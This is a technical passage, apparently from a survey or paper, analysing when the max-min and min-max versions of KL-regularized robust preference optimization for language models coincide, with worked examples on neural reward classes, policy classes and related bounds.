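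Numerical errors still matter when the gap is zero. In the earlier convex class of all (t, 1 − t), with a reference policy that assigns probability 0.8 to a and with β = 0.01, the minimizing reward is (0.493, 0.507). Its KL-optimal policy is the coin toss, with a worst-case value of 0.498. If the computation stops at (0.5, 0.5) instead, the min-max objective is only 0.002 above its minimum, but the KL-optimal policy is π_ref, whose worst-case value is 0.2. An error of 0.007 in each score therefore lowers the worst-case value by 0.298. The smaller β is, the more precisely a computation must find r̂ to identify the policy, and the failure at β = 0 is the limit of this behaviour.

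With many prompts, the bound applies only to the average divergence. If the average is at most 0.01, a prompt that makes up 1% of the distribution could still have a divergence of 1, and a rarer prompt could have an even larger one.

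## How neural reward and policy classes break the conditions

The exchange theorems assume a convex or convex-like reward class, and Liu and colleagues let the developer choose any policy whose responses π_ref can also produce. In practice, both players are neural networks with a fixed number of weights. The theorems require that for any two rewards available to the adversary, their average or a substitute for it is also available, whatever weights produce it. This differs from the usual sense in which neural networks are called non-convex, which concerns the training loss as a function of the weights.

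### Convexity in weights and convexity in functions

The max-min and min-max values can be equal even when the preference loss is not convex in the reward model's weights. Suppose a reward model for two responses, a and b, has two weights, u and v, and a's reward minus b's is uv. If a wins the only comparison, the preference loss is log(1 + exp(−uv)). The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a reward difference of 4 and a loss of 0.02. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69, so the loss is not convex in the weights. The reward class is still convex because uv can equal any number, so the max-min and min-max values are equal.

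A slightly larger case shows the opposite problem. Encode three responses as the inputs x = −1, 0 and 1, and score them with a network that has one hidden unit:

r(x) = v · max(0, wx + b) + c.

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation, which is the nonlinear function inside a network. As x increases, the scores of this network can rise or fall, but not both. It can produce (0, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0) but not their average, (1, 2, 1), so its reward class is not convex. A network with two hidden units can produce any three scores, so its reward class is convex.

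We can see the effect on the exchange in an example where all scores must lie between 0 and 2, β = η = 1, the reference policy is uniform, there are no comparisons, and the baseline always gives the middle response.

| Reward network | Max-min value | Min-max value | Gap | Worst case of the min-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden unit | −0.547 | −0.340 | 0.207 | −1.150 |
| two hidden units | −0.859 | −0.859 | 0 | −0.859 |

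With one hidden unit, an adversary who moves second lowers the score of whichever outer response is likelier. An adversary who moves first must choose which one to lower without knowing the policy. If it chooses (0, 2, 2), the developer's best policy gives the first response a probability of 6% and the others 47% each. This policy scores much worse under the reward (2, 2, 0). A second hidden unit makes the adversary stronger, so both values fall, but the developer's actual worst case then matches the computed one.

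In general, the average of two networks with n hidden units is a network with 2n hidden units: place the two side by side and halve their output weights. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that n units are not enough to reproduce every such average. Their theorem covers standard feedforward networks with at least one hidden layer, whose inputs range over a region of space. The functions that such an architecture can produce form a convex set only if the activation is a polynomial, which no common activation is. The proof is a counting argument:

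1. Call a function a centre of the class if the straight line from it to every other member stays inside the class. The number of linearly independent centres is at most the number of weights.
2. In a convex class every member is a centre, so a convex class has at most that many linearly independent members.
3. Shifting the input of a network gives another network of the same architecture. If the activation is not a polynomial, these shifted copies supply infinitely many linearly independent functions, which contradicts step 2.

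Text is discrete, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. On a finite list of inputs, a network with as many hidden units as inputs can represent every reward, and the class of all rewards is convex. But there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so even a network with a trillion (10¹²) weights is far too small to do this. By the counting argument, if P weights generate a convex class, every member is one fixed function plus a weighted sum of the same P or fewer other functions. A linear reward model with fixed features has this form, but a network that also learns its features generally does not, so its reward class is generally not convex.

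Petersen and colleagues also ask whether the class might be nearly convex, with every average of its networks within some distance ε of a network in the class. They show that for common activations such as the ReLU, no ε is large enough, because scaling up the output weights scales up the distance too. Multiplying the weights by a million turns a distance of 0.001 into 1,000. This argument needs unbounded scores. If scores lie between 0 and R, every average is within R/2 of the constant function R/2, so the theorem doesn't determine how far a class of bounded reward models is from convexity.

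*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the point to preference training. It notes that the equality of the two values "is not guaranteed to hold" for a class of neural networks and says that the convexity conditions fail in practice for large language models. The supporting proof concerns a class of two rewards, so it shows that the exchange can fail without convexity but does not show how large the gap is for a real model.

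### A curved reward class

A nonconvex class can still have no gap. Much depends on the direction in which the class bends, as a class with a single weight shows. Let w range from −1 to 1, and let the scores of three responses a, b and c be

r_w = (w, −w, −w²).

A square like this arises when a signal passes through the same weight twice. Take a uniform reference policy, β = η = 1, no comparisons, and a baseline that gives a and b half the time each. The baseline's expected reward is then 0 for every w, and

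φ(π, r_w) = w · [π(a) − π(b)] − w² · π(c) − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If the developer moves first, the adversary minimizes a concave function of w, so it picks an end of the range, 1 or −1. The worst case is −|π(a) − π(b)| − π(c), minus the KL penalty. The developer does best by making a and b equally likely, which leaves the same problem as a fixed reward of (0, 0, −1). The solution gives a and b 42% each and c 16%, and its value is log[(2 + 1/e)/3] = −0.237.

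If the adversary moves first, it minimizes

log[(e^w + e^(−w) + e^(−w²))/3].

For small w, the first two terms together increase by w² and the third decreases by w², leaving a net change of about 7w⁴/12. This is positive, and the whole expression exceeds its value at w = 0 for every other w in the range. The min-max value is therefore log 1 = 0, and the gap is 0.237. The minimizing reward is (0, 0, 0), which makes the min-max policy uniform. This policy's worst case, at w = 1 or w = −1, is −0.333, so the exchange lowers the developer's worst-case value by 0.097.

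The adversary would like to commit to (0, 0, −1), the average of the two ends of the curve. But the only reward on the curve that gives a and b the same score is (0, 0, 0), which gives c a score of 0 instead of −1.

If the last score is +w² instead of −w², the class is still a nonconvex curve, since it doesn't contain (0, 0, 1), the average of its ends. But for any two weights, the reward at their average weight equals the average of their rewards on a and b and is no higher than that average on c, so the objective is convex-like. Both values are 0, and the uniform policy solves both problems.

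In this second example φ is convex in w for every policy, so averaging weights can replace averaging functions. The baseline makes it difficult for a network to satisfy Assumption 5.5 in this way. Suppose there is one prompt, no comparisons, and a baseline that can give every response. The developer may choose a policy that always gives response a, so the advantage r(a) − E_base[r] must be convex in the weights, and the same holds for every other response. But the advantages average to zero under the baseline, so each one is minus a weighted sum of convex functions and is therefore also concave. Since each advantage is both convex and concave, it must be linear in the weights plus a constant. The reward model must therefore have this form too, apart from a shift common to all responses.

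The curve with +w² is convex-like only because the baseline never gives c. A uniform baseline would remove that property but leave the gap at zero. It would also close the gap for the curve with −w². π_ref would then score exactly 0 under every reward, and no policy would score above 0 under the reward (0, 0, 0), so both values would be 0. This depends on the class containing a constant reward. The class with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) has none, and its gap stays at 0.120 when the baseline is π_ref.

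### A one-parameter policy class

The policy network can cause a gap even if the reward class is convex and compact. Suppose the language model has one parameter θ and gives three responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), 1 and e^θ. Let the reward class contain every vector (t, 0, 1 − t) with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, and take β = 0.1, η = 1, a uniform reference policy, no baseline and no comparisons.

If the developer moves first, the adversary gives the whole reward to the less likely of the two outer responses. The developer's value is that response's probability minus the KL penalty. The probability is highest and the penalty lowest at θ = 0, where the policy is uniform, so the max-min value is 0.333.

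An adversary who moves first does best with t = ½, because the game is symmetric in the two outer responses. Each outer response then has reward ½, and the middle one has reward 0. To avoid the middle response, a developer limited to this policy class must favour one outer response over the other. The best choices are θ = 4.85 and θ = −4.85, each of which gives one outer response a probability of 99.2%. The min-max value is 0.391, which is 0.058 above the max-min value.

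The loss from using the min-max policy is much larger than the gap. At θ = 4.85, the policy almost always gives the third response. If the true reward is (1, 0, 0), its expected reward is almost zero and its KL penalty is 0.105, so its value is −0.105, compared with 0.333 for the uniform policy.

The class does not contain mixtures of its policies. The average of the policies at θ = 4.85 and θ = −4.85 gives each outer response 49.6% and has a worst-case value of 0.460. This average is outside the class because, for every θ, the product of the two outer probabilities equals the square of the middle one, so the only policy in the class with equal outer probabilities is the uniform one.

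The proof of Theorem 5.6 fails at a second step here because the best response is no longer unique. The reward (½, 0, ½) has two best responses, one on each side of θ = 0, so a developer who closed the gap in some other way would still not know which one to use.

The RPO loss of Liu and colleagues avoids this particular failure. Minimizing it over θ amounts to solving a min-max problem with implied rewards β · log(π_θ/π_ref), where the developer may choose any policy. The best response to each implied reward is π_θ itself, so the network can always represent it. The convexity condition therefore applies to the set of log-probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt.

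In the example, the implied rewards are βθ · (−1, 0, 1), which form a straight line. The same policies form a nonconvex set of probabilities but a convex set of implied rewards. The exchange is valid for this reward class, but the class is very narrow because it contains only rewards in which the third response's reward exceeds the second's by as much as the second's exceeds the first's. The pessimistic guarantee assumes that the class contains the true reward, so it does not apply if the true reward is (1, 0, 1).

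For a large language model, neither kind of convexity is guaranteed. Averaging the implied rewards of two models means taking the geometric mean of the probabilities they give to each whole response and then renormalizing over all responses. A language model generates one token at a time, so to match this average it would have to account for all possible continuations when setting each token's probability. Averaging the two models' next-token scores gives a different result.

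### Unbounded weights

If the weights have no limit, a network class may contain no minimizing reward, and without one there is no min-max policy.

The exponential linear unit, an activation equal to x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones, shows how a limit can escape. Two hidden units can compute

n · [ρ(x + 1/n) − ρ(x)],

where ρ is the activation. As n grows, this approaches the slope of ρ, which has a kink at 0. Networks built from this activation have no kinks, so none of them equals the limit, and the weights needed to approach it grow like n. Petersen and colleagues prove results of this kind for all common activations when distance is an average over inputs. When distance is the largest difference in score, they prove it for all common activations except the ReLU and a close variant. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) extends the finding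 to distances that also compare derivatives.

If a target function has no best approximation in the class, the weights must grow without bound in any sequence of networks whose error approaches the infimum. Petersen and colleagues call this "exploding weights" and show that it also occurs when training minimizes squared error on a growing sample.

Limiting the size of the weights fixes this, as it does for linear rewards, because a network's scores also depend continuously on its weights. But the limit does not make the class convex, because the network with one hidden unit still cannot produce scores that rise and then fall, however small its weights are.

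### Local minima

Training may also stop at a point that is not the minimum. This is only an optimization failure, because the exchange theorems compare exact optimal values, regardless of the method used to find them.

Suppose that a beats b in every comparison, β = η = 1, and the reference and baseline policies both choose a and b with equal probability. The exact min-max reward is higher for a than for b by log 3 ≈ 1.10, and its KL-optimal policy chooses a with probability 0.75. This policy also solves the max-min problem, with a worst-case value of 0.432.

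Now let the reward model have a single weight w, with a's lead equal to (w³ − 3w)/4. The lead can take any value, so the class is convex and the duality gap is zero. Gradient descent that starts at w = 0 with small steps moves towards w = −1, where the lead reaches a local peak of 0.5. It stops there because a small step in either direction would reduce the lead and raise the objective. The resulting policy outputs a 62% of the time, and its worst-case value is only 0.342.

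The bound from the previous section limits the KL divergence between the two policies to (δ + ε)/(ηβ). Here δ is 0 and ε is 0.073, so this error is entirely in ε. A smaller duality gap could not help, but a better starting point or a different network might. Petersen and colleagues cite several studies in which training can reach a global minimum if the network has many more weights than the data require.

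They also identify a cause of slow training. Two networks can have nearly identical scores even though every set of weights that produces the first network's scores is far from every set that produces the second's. An optimizer can therefore have a small error while its weights are still far from optimal, and the small error leads to small steps. The distance between weights doesn't itself affect the policy, which depends only on the scores, but a small β requires very accurate scores, so the last part of training can matter.

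### A KL-optimal policy that the network cannot represent

If the policy network cannot represent the KL-optimal policy π_r, a developer with a separate reward model can still search for the best policy the network can represent. DPO and RPO instead fit the comparisons through the policy's own log-probabilities, so any limit on the policies the network can represent also limits the rewards they can fit.

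*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, which uses a separate reward model. The comparison assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, so neither noise nor local minima can explain the differences.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the KL-optimal policy | both methods find it | DPO finds it; two-stage RLHF may not |
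| Policy network cannot | two-stage RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not | either may do better |

In the lower left case, Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which DPO ends with a strictly lower penalized reward. Collecting new comparisons during training does not close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the DPO objective closer to the true one. The upper right case is also realistic. Shi and colleagues cite an early RLHF system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

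*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how badly DPO can do. Its example uses the one-parameter policy class described above, with the responses in a different order. Three responses have true rewards 3, 2 and 1. The policy's probabilities for the best, second-best and worst responses are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. Nearly all comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst.

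1. The true lead in these comparisons is 1, and the policy's implied lead is βθ. DPO therefore sets θ close to 1/β, which is positive.
2. A positive θ makes the second-best response likelier, as it should. But the same parameter also makes the best response less likely.
3. At β = 1 the policy gives the best response 9%, the second-best 67% and the worst 24%. Its expected reward is 1.85, compared with 2 before training.

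With an accurate reward model, two-stage RLHF would move θ in the other direction. At β = 1, it would give the best response a probability of about 66% and reach an expected reward of 2.42. Gopalan and colleagues prove the reversal for a sufficiently large β, but this calculation shows that β does not need to be large.

The exchange does not cause this failure, since DPO does not use it. The policy gets worse even with unlimited data and a uniform reference policy that covers every response. RPO includes the same DPO loss, so it has the same weakness in addition to any duality gap.

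Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a remedy, which adds a free variable to the implied reward of each response in the data. It penalizes these variables unless they represent reward differences that the policy could not respond to near π_ref. The variables can then account for the part of the true reward that the network cannot express, so θ does not have to.

AuxDPO was tested on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 25.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Training on a general preference dataset raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on part of MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO is what one would expect if the limits of the network were distorting DPO's implied rewards, but this evidence is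 indirect, since AuxDPO's extra variables could also help for other reasons, such as absorbing noisy labels.

When β is large, training keeps the policy close to π_ref, and log-probabilities there are nearly linear in the weights. The implied rewards that training can reach then form an approximately linear class, and a linear class is convex. Gopalan and colleagues show that the approximation error falls below any chosen tolerance once β is large enough. A strong KL penalty therefore brings RPO closer to satisfying the convexity condition, though they do not draw this conclusion. One of the experiments by Liu and colleagues uses a β of 0.01, which lets the policy move much further from π_ref, so the linear approximation may no longer hold.

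## Ways to restore the exchange or bound its error

When the reward class is not convex, an adversary who moves first may be unable to choose the average of two rewards, which creates the duality gap. One fix is to add these averages to the class. Other approaches keep the class and bound the gap, or solve the max-min problem directly, without the exchange.

### Letting the adversary mix reward models

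The convex hull of a reward class is the set of all weighted averages of its members. Suppose first that φ has no preference loss. A policy's value under an averaged reward is then the same weighted average of its values under the members, which is never below the lowest of them. Adding the averages to the class therefore doesn't help an adversary who moves second, and the max-min value and policy stay the same. It can help an adversary who moves first, and the min-max value falls to the max-min value. The min-max policy for the hull therefore solves the max-min problem for the original class.

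For m fixed reward models r₁, …, r_m, the computation is to minimize

E[β · log Σ π_ref(a|x) · exp(Σ wᵢ · rᵢ(x, a)/β)] − Σ wᵢ · E_base[rᵢ]

over weights wᵢ that are nonnegative and add up to 1. This is a convex problem with only m − 1 free numbers, and its solution is the KL-optimal policy for the averaged reward.

The convex hull of the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the earlier class of all (t, 1 − t). With a uniform π_ref, β = 1 and no baseline, the best weights on the two rewards are equal, and the resulting policy chooses each response with probability 1/2. Its worst-case regularized value is 0.5, compared with 0.158 for a policy optimized for only one of the two rewards.

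For the curve (w, −w, −w²), with w between −1 and 1, the adversary does best by mixing w = −1 and w = 1 equally, which gives (0, 0, −1). The mixture needs only these two members, although the class is infinite. It restores the max-min policy, (0.422, 0.422, 0.155), with a worst case of −0.237 instead of −0.333.

Once φ includes the preference loss, there are two ways to charge the adversary for a mixture:

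- **Average of the losses, Σ wᵢ · L(rᵢ).** This is equivalent to drawing one reward model at random with probabilities wᵢ. φ is linear in the weights, so the max-min problem is still unchanged.
- **Loss of the average, L(Σ wᵢ · rᵢ).** This treats the hull as the new reward class. Because the loss is convex, an average can fit the data better than its members do, so even an adversary who moves second may gain. The max-min problem can then change.

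Suppose a and b each win half of their comparisons, π_ref assigns probability 0.8 to a, and η = β = 1. The class containing the reward models (1, 0) and (0, 1) then has no gap, and its max-min policy assigns probability 0.595 to a. If the adversary can average the two models and the penalty is the average of their losses, the policy stays the same. If the penalty is instead the loss of the averaged model, the adversary chooses (0.153, 0.847), the probability of a rises to 0.667, and the max-min value falls from 1.109 to 1.088. The fall never exceeds the largest improvement in fit that averaging can produce, which is 0.120 here. If the models differ only on responses that appear in no comparison, averaging cannot improve the fit, and the two penalties are equal.

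RPO applies the preference loss to a single implied reward, so it corresponds to the second charge. To use the first, a developer has to train m explicit reward models, find the weights, and then train the policy on the averaged reward.

### Mixture weights during text generation

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use mixture weights to balance objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each objective has its own reward model, and there is no preference loss. The language model itself stays fixed, and the method, RMOD, steers it while it writes:

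1. Sample several continuations of the text so far, typically 16 continuations of 16 tokens each.
2. For each objective and continuation, predict the final reward if the reference model finishes the response.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent on the log-sum of exponentials above, with predicted rewards in place of rewards.
4. Keep the continuation with the highest weighted prediction, and repeat.

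Son and colleagues prove that the exact weights and their KL-optimal policy form an equilibrium. The algorithm only approximates this equilibrium. Step 4 takes the top candidate instead of sampling from the KL-optimal policy. The printed formula for step 3 also counts each candidate's probability under π_ref twice, once through the sampling and once as an explicit factor. The adversary also differs from the one in φ, because it chooses new weights for every prompt and every block of text, whereas an adversary limited to the hull must use the same weights for all prompts.

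The experiments used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A response won a comparison if its lowest score across objectives exceeded that of the reference model's response. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, against 57.6% for equal weights. If this comparison also used 1,024 prompts, as other tests on the dataset did, the standard error of each figure would be about 1.5 percentage points, as large as the difference. With reward models as judges, Son and colleagues report leads of up to 20% over the baselines. Finding the weights adds less than 4.5% to the running time of comparable decoding methods, but all of these methods are slow. RMOD takes 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the reference model alone.

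### Using wider networks to represent averages

For a class of networks, there is no short list of models to mix. But a wide network can represent the average of several narrow ones. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, turn this into an approximate minimax theorem. They assume that the payoff is concave in one player's model and convex in the other's, where a model is a function or probability distribution, not a list of weights. The penalized objective φ meets this assumption. They then argue in three steps:

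1. If both classes of models are compact, the two orders of optimization have the same value over the convex hulls.
2. If the payoff is also bilinear, a player can come within ε of that value by averaging at most (4D²p/ε²) · log(6BL/ε²) models. Here D is the largest change in payoff that the player can cause, p is the opponent's number of parameters, B bounds the size of the weights, and L bounds how fast the payoff changes with them.
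3. One network with K · p parameters can represent the average of K networks with p parameters each. A similar construction approximates mixtures of certain generated distributions.

Together, these steps show that some pair of large networks is approximately optimal against all sufficiently small ones. If each large network has p parameters, each small one can have up to about C · ε · √(p/log(B√p/ε)) parameters, where C is a constant that depends on the game.

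These bounds are weak at the scale of language models. With D = 1, ε = 0.1 and a 7-billion-parameter policy, step 2 allows for 2.8 trillion reward models, even without the logarithm. For a pair of 7-billion-parameter networks, the final theorem's guarantee would cover only opponents with about 2,000 · C parameters. Both results also require a bilinear payoff, but φ is not bilinear.

Gidel and colleagues expect the number of models to be much smaller in practice, and in the examples above it is one or two. They also trained a single pair of small networks on Colonel Blotto, a game where two players divide their soldiers among battlefields. The networks learned strategies that were hard to exploit, although this setting did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

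Averaging by widening also gives a bound for φ itself, which Gidel and colleagues do not state. Let Rₙ be the class of reward networks with one hidden layer of n units and scores between fixed limits, and let the developer choose any policy.

1. Over the hull of Rₙ, the two orders have the same value.
2. This value is at most the max-min value for Rₙ, because the hull only gives the adversary more choices.
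3. Some average of K networks comes as close as desired to the hull's min-max value, and that average is a network with Kn hidden units. The min-max value for the wider class R_Kn is therefore at most the max-min value for Rₙ, up to a small error.
4. Subtracting the max-min value for R_Kn shows that the gap of the wider class is at most

(max-min value for Rₙ) − (max-min value for R_Kn),

up to the same error.

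If widening the reward network barely lowers the max-min value, the wide network has almost no gap. In the earlier example, the max-min value was −0.547 with one hidden unit and −0.859 with two, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.312 for two units, though the actual gap is zero.

### Bounding the gap by the limits of the policy class

A similar bound applies when the policy network causes the gap. If the reward class is convex, the min-max and max-min values are equal when all policies are available. Limiting the policy class cannot raise the min-max value, so the gap is at most the amount by which the limit lowers the max-min value. In the earlier one-parameter policy class, the limit lowers the max-min value from 0.460 to 0.333, so the gap is at most 0.127, and its actual value is 0.058.

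Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, develop this kind of bound for constrained problems like the earlier one, with a main reward V₀ and thresholds cᵢ for other rewards Vᵢ. The min-max problem uses the Lagrangian

V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ · (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0.

The minimizing player chooses the constraint multipliers λᵢ, not a reward model. The set of permitted multipliers is convex and the Lagrangian is linear in them, so the difficulty with nonconvex reward classes cannot arise. The theorems can therefore help only with the policy side.

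The gap is zero if the developer can use any policy, the rewards are bounded, and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is another that visits states and takes actions with the average of their frequencies, so for each reward it earns the average of what the two policies earn.

For a network, Paternain and colleagues assume that it can imitate every policy closely. In every state, its probabilities must differ from those of the target policy by at most ε in total. For a single decision, as when a model writes one response, the min-max value for the network is then below the optimal value for all policies by at most

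(B₀ + B · Σ λᵢ) · ε,

where B₀ bounds the main reward, B bounds all the rewards, and the λᵢ are the optimal multipliers for slightly stricter constraints. In their experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without using an unsafe bridge. The gap grew as the policy treated larger blocks of the grid as a single state.

The assumption is hard to satisfy because it applies to every policy, including useless ones. The one-parameter class never gives the middle response a probability above ⅓, so its ε is at least 4/3 out of a maximum of 2, which makes the bound almost uninformative. For a language model, ε would have to be small for every prompt and every possible distribution over responses. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks in use are not universal approximators in this sense.

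Work on language models uses the same approach. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods based on multipliers can find the best constrained policy, up to a "parametrization gap" between the model and the set of all policies. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a model to turn questions into database queries, proves that the gap is zero if the model can represent every policy. With only a few multipliers, solving the min-max problem can also take little compute. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) derives an explicit formula for the inner maximum, as with β · log Z, and finds the multipliers before training the policy.

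Even with all policies available, the gap can become positive if the adversary chooses more than the multipliers. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a constrained problem in which the adversary also chooses a transition probability from an interval. The gap is zero if the interval is a single point and positive otherwise. Zero-gap results for multipliers therefore don't automatically extend to games in which the adversary also controls something else, such as the reward.

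### Training on the max-min problem directly

A developer can also avoid the exchange by repeatedly finding the worst reward for the current policy and improving the policy against it. This optimizes the correct objective whatever the duality gap is. The worst-case value, min over r of φ(π, r), is a minimum of functions that are concave in the policy, so it is concave for any reward class. A nonconvex reward network makes the worst reward harder to find, but any local maximum over policies is still a global one.

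Small policy updates work better than large ones. With the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, β = 1 and a uniform π_ref, the probability of a alternates between 0.731 and 0.269 forever if the developer jumps to the KL-optimal policy each time. If the developer instead starts at 0.731 and moves by 0.05 times the gradient at each step, the probability passes ½ on the third step and then stays within 0.05 of it. The developer can also respond to the average of all past worst-case rewards, which approaches (½, ½). This again mixes reward models, but finds them during training.

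The main drawback is the computation needed to solve the inner problem. If a training run makes 1,000 policy updates and each requires 100 updates of the reward model, the reward model needs 100,000 updates, while RPO needs no separate reward model. The developer must also sample responses from the changing policy and keep more networks in memory. Memory is also a concern in constrained alignment, where *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces the number of trained models from three to two.

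It is cheaper to give each player one gradient step at a time, but this can fail even without a gap. For the convex class of all (t, 1 − t), let u be the probability of a minus ½, and let d be a's lead in reward. Near the solution, φ is approximately

½ + u · d − 2β · u².

The developer increases u when d is positive, and the adversary decreases d when u is positive, so the pair circles the solution. The KL penalty turns the circle into an inward spiral. If both players move continuously, their distance from the solution shrinks like exp(−2βt), so at β = 0.01 they circle more than five times before that distance halves. If they take simultaneous steps of size s, the spiral turns outward once s exceeds 4β, which is 0.04 when β = 0.01. If they take turns instead, this limit no longer applies for small steps, but convergence is still slow when β is small.

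Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove that such training converges for some nonlinear models. In their games, the payoff is convex-concave in the models' outputs but not in their parameters. They make four assumptions:

- The game between outputs has a saddle point.
- The payoff is strictly convex for one player or strictly concave for the other. The KL penalty provides this for φ.
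- Each output has its own parameters, which no other output shares.
- The starting point is "safe", meaning that gradient steps on each output alone could reach its value at the saddle point.

The theorem covers continuous updates. Without strict convexity or concavity, the players may cycle forever. A small quadratic penalty restores convergence but slightly moves the solution.

In the earlier reward model with a single weight w, starting from w = 0 is unsafe because training stalled at a lead of 0.5, below the solution's lead of 1.10. Gradient steps from w = 1.5 can reach 1.10. Language models and reward networks violate the third assumption because changing one weight changes the probabilities or scores of many responses.

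Practical results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues say that methods that iteratively update a policy and multipliers "often fail to converge", even though the adversary controls only a few numbers. In the grid experiment of Paternain and colleagues, replacing the exact best policy with a single gradient step made the gap shrink more slowly, and the result only came close to the solution. But *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which trains for the worst-off of several groups with different preferences, reports that its model's responses were both positive and concise, as the two groups in its test wanted.

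### Convex classes need more data

Adding weighted averages of the reward models to the reward class can make the true reward harder to identify. The error bound of Liu and colleagues grows with the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, which counts how many rewards are needed to approximate every member of the class. For five fixed reward models, this logarithm is at most log 5, or about 1.6. For their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages, a standard estimate gives 56 when scores lie between 0 and 1 and there are 60,000 comparisons, because the bound requires a very fine approximation. The square root is then about six times as large, so keeping the error bound at the same value would require roughly 35 times as many comparisons if nothing else changed.

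The bound also contains a coverage coefficient, which can increase much more. It measures how wrong a reward can be about the policy of interest, relative to its error on the comparisons. Suppose the class has three rewards for a, b and c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| r₁ | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| r₂ | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

The data compare only a with b, and the baseline is "always a". The true reward puts a ahead of b by 0.5, r₁ by 0.7 and r₂ by 0.3. Enough comparisons therefore rule out r₁ and r₂ and show that c is the best response, even though the data include no comparisons with c. For the policy "always c", r₁ and r₂ are each off by 1 on its advantage over the baseline and by 0.2 on the difference between a and b, so the coefficient is 1/0.2 = 5.

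The average of r₁ and r₂ is (1, 0.5, 1). It matches the true reward on a and b but undervalues c by 1, so the coefficient for the hull is infinite. No amount of data comparing a with b can then show that c is better than a, and the guarantee for "always c" no longer holds.

Penalizing the adversary by the average of the losses avoids this problem. The loss for a mixture of r₁ and r₂ then includes a penalty for the poor fit of each, and the guarantee for the original three rewards still applies. With a network class, however, the adversary would have to choose a probability distribution over network weights, which Gidel and colleagues consider impractical. RPO cannot use this penalty either, because it represents the reward by a single policy. A developer who relies on RPO therefore needs a class that is nearly convex for the exchange, narrow enough to learn from limited data, and still contains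 the true reward.

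## What guarantees and experiments show about the exchanged objective

The pessimistic guarantee bounds how far the learned policy's true expected reward can fall below that of a chosen target policy. The bound depends on how well the comparison data cover the target policy.

### Partial coverage

Coverage is partial when the data cover the target but not necessarily other policies. To compute the coverage coefficient C of Liu and colleagues, take two numbers for each reward r in the class:

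- how far r understates the target's advantage over the baseline policy, relative to the true reward r*;
- the root-mean-square error of r on the reward differences between compared responses.

C is the largest ratio of the first number to the second over the whole class, or zero if no reward understates the target.

Suppose the class contains all rewards, the baseline always gives a, and the target always gives c. A fraction q of the comparisons are between a and c, and the rest are between a and b. The worst reward is correct for b and too low for c by some amount, say 1. Its root-mean-square error is then √q, so C = 1/√q. C is 1 if every comparison involves c, 10 if one in a hundred does, and infinite if none does.

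C is at most the largest value, over all pairs of responses, of how often the target and the baseline would produce the pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data. This bound is useless for long texts, because hardly any particular pair appears in a dataset. C can still be small if the reward class is narrow enough that errors on new texts also show up as errors on the texts in the data.

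### The bound for the max-min policy

Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues concerns the max-min problem. It assumes that the class contains the true reward and that all scores lie between 0 and R, but it does not assume that the class is convex. With β = 1/√N and a suitable η, the max-min policy's shortfall against a target π is, with probability at least 95%, at most

[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√N),

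where N is the number of comparisons, ι = √log(20 · 𝒩), and 𝒩 is the covering number of the reward class. The proof goes as follows:

1. The max-min policy has the highest worst-case value, so its worst case is at least as good as the target's.
2. The true reward is in the class, so the max-min policy's value under r* is at least its worst case.
3. Together, these facts bound the shortfall by the largest value, over rewards r, of [how far r understates the target's advantage] + [L(r*) − L(r)]/η, plus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).
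4. Let Δ be the error of r on the comparisons. By the definition of C, the first bracket is at most CΔ. With high probability, the second is at most 3ι²/N − 2κ²Δ², where κ = 1/(1 + e^R)².
5. As Δ grows, the gain CΔ grows in proportion, but the penalty 2κ²Δ²/η grows with the square. The difference is never more than C²η/(8κ²).
6. A larger η raises this term and lowers 3ι²/(ηN). An η of order 1/√N balances them.

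(The theorem states the right η, 2√6 · κι/√N. The value printed at the end of the proof lacks the factor κ.)

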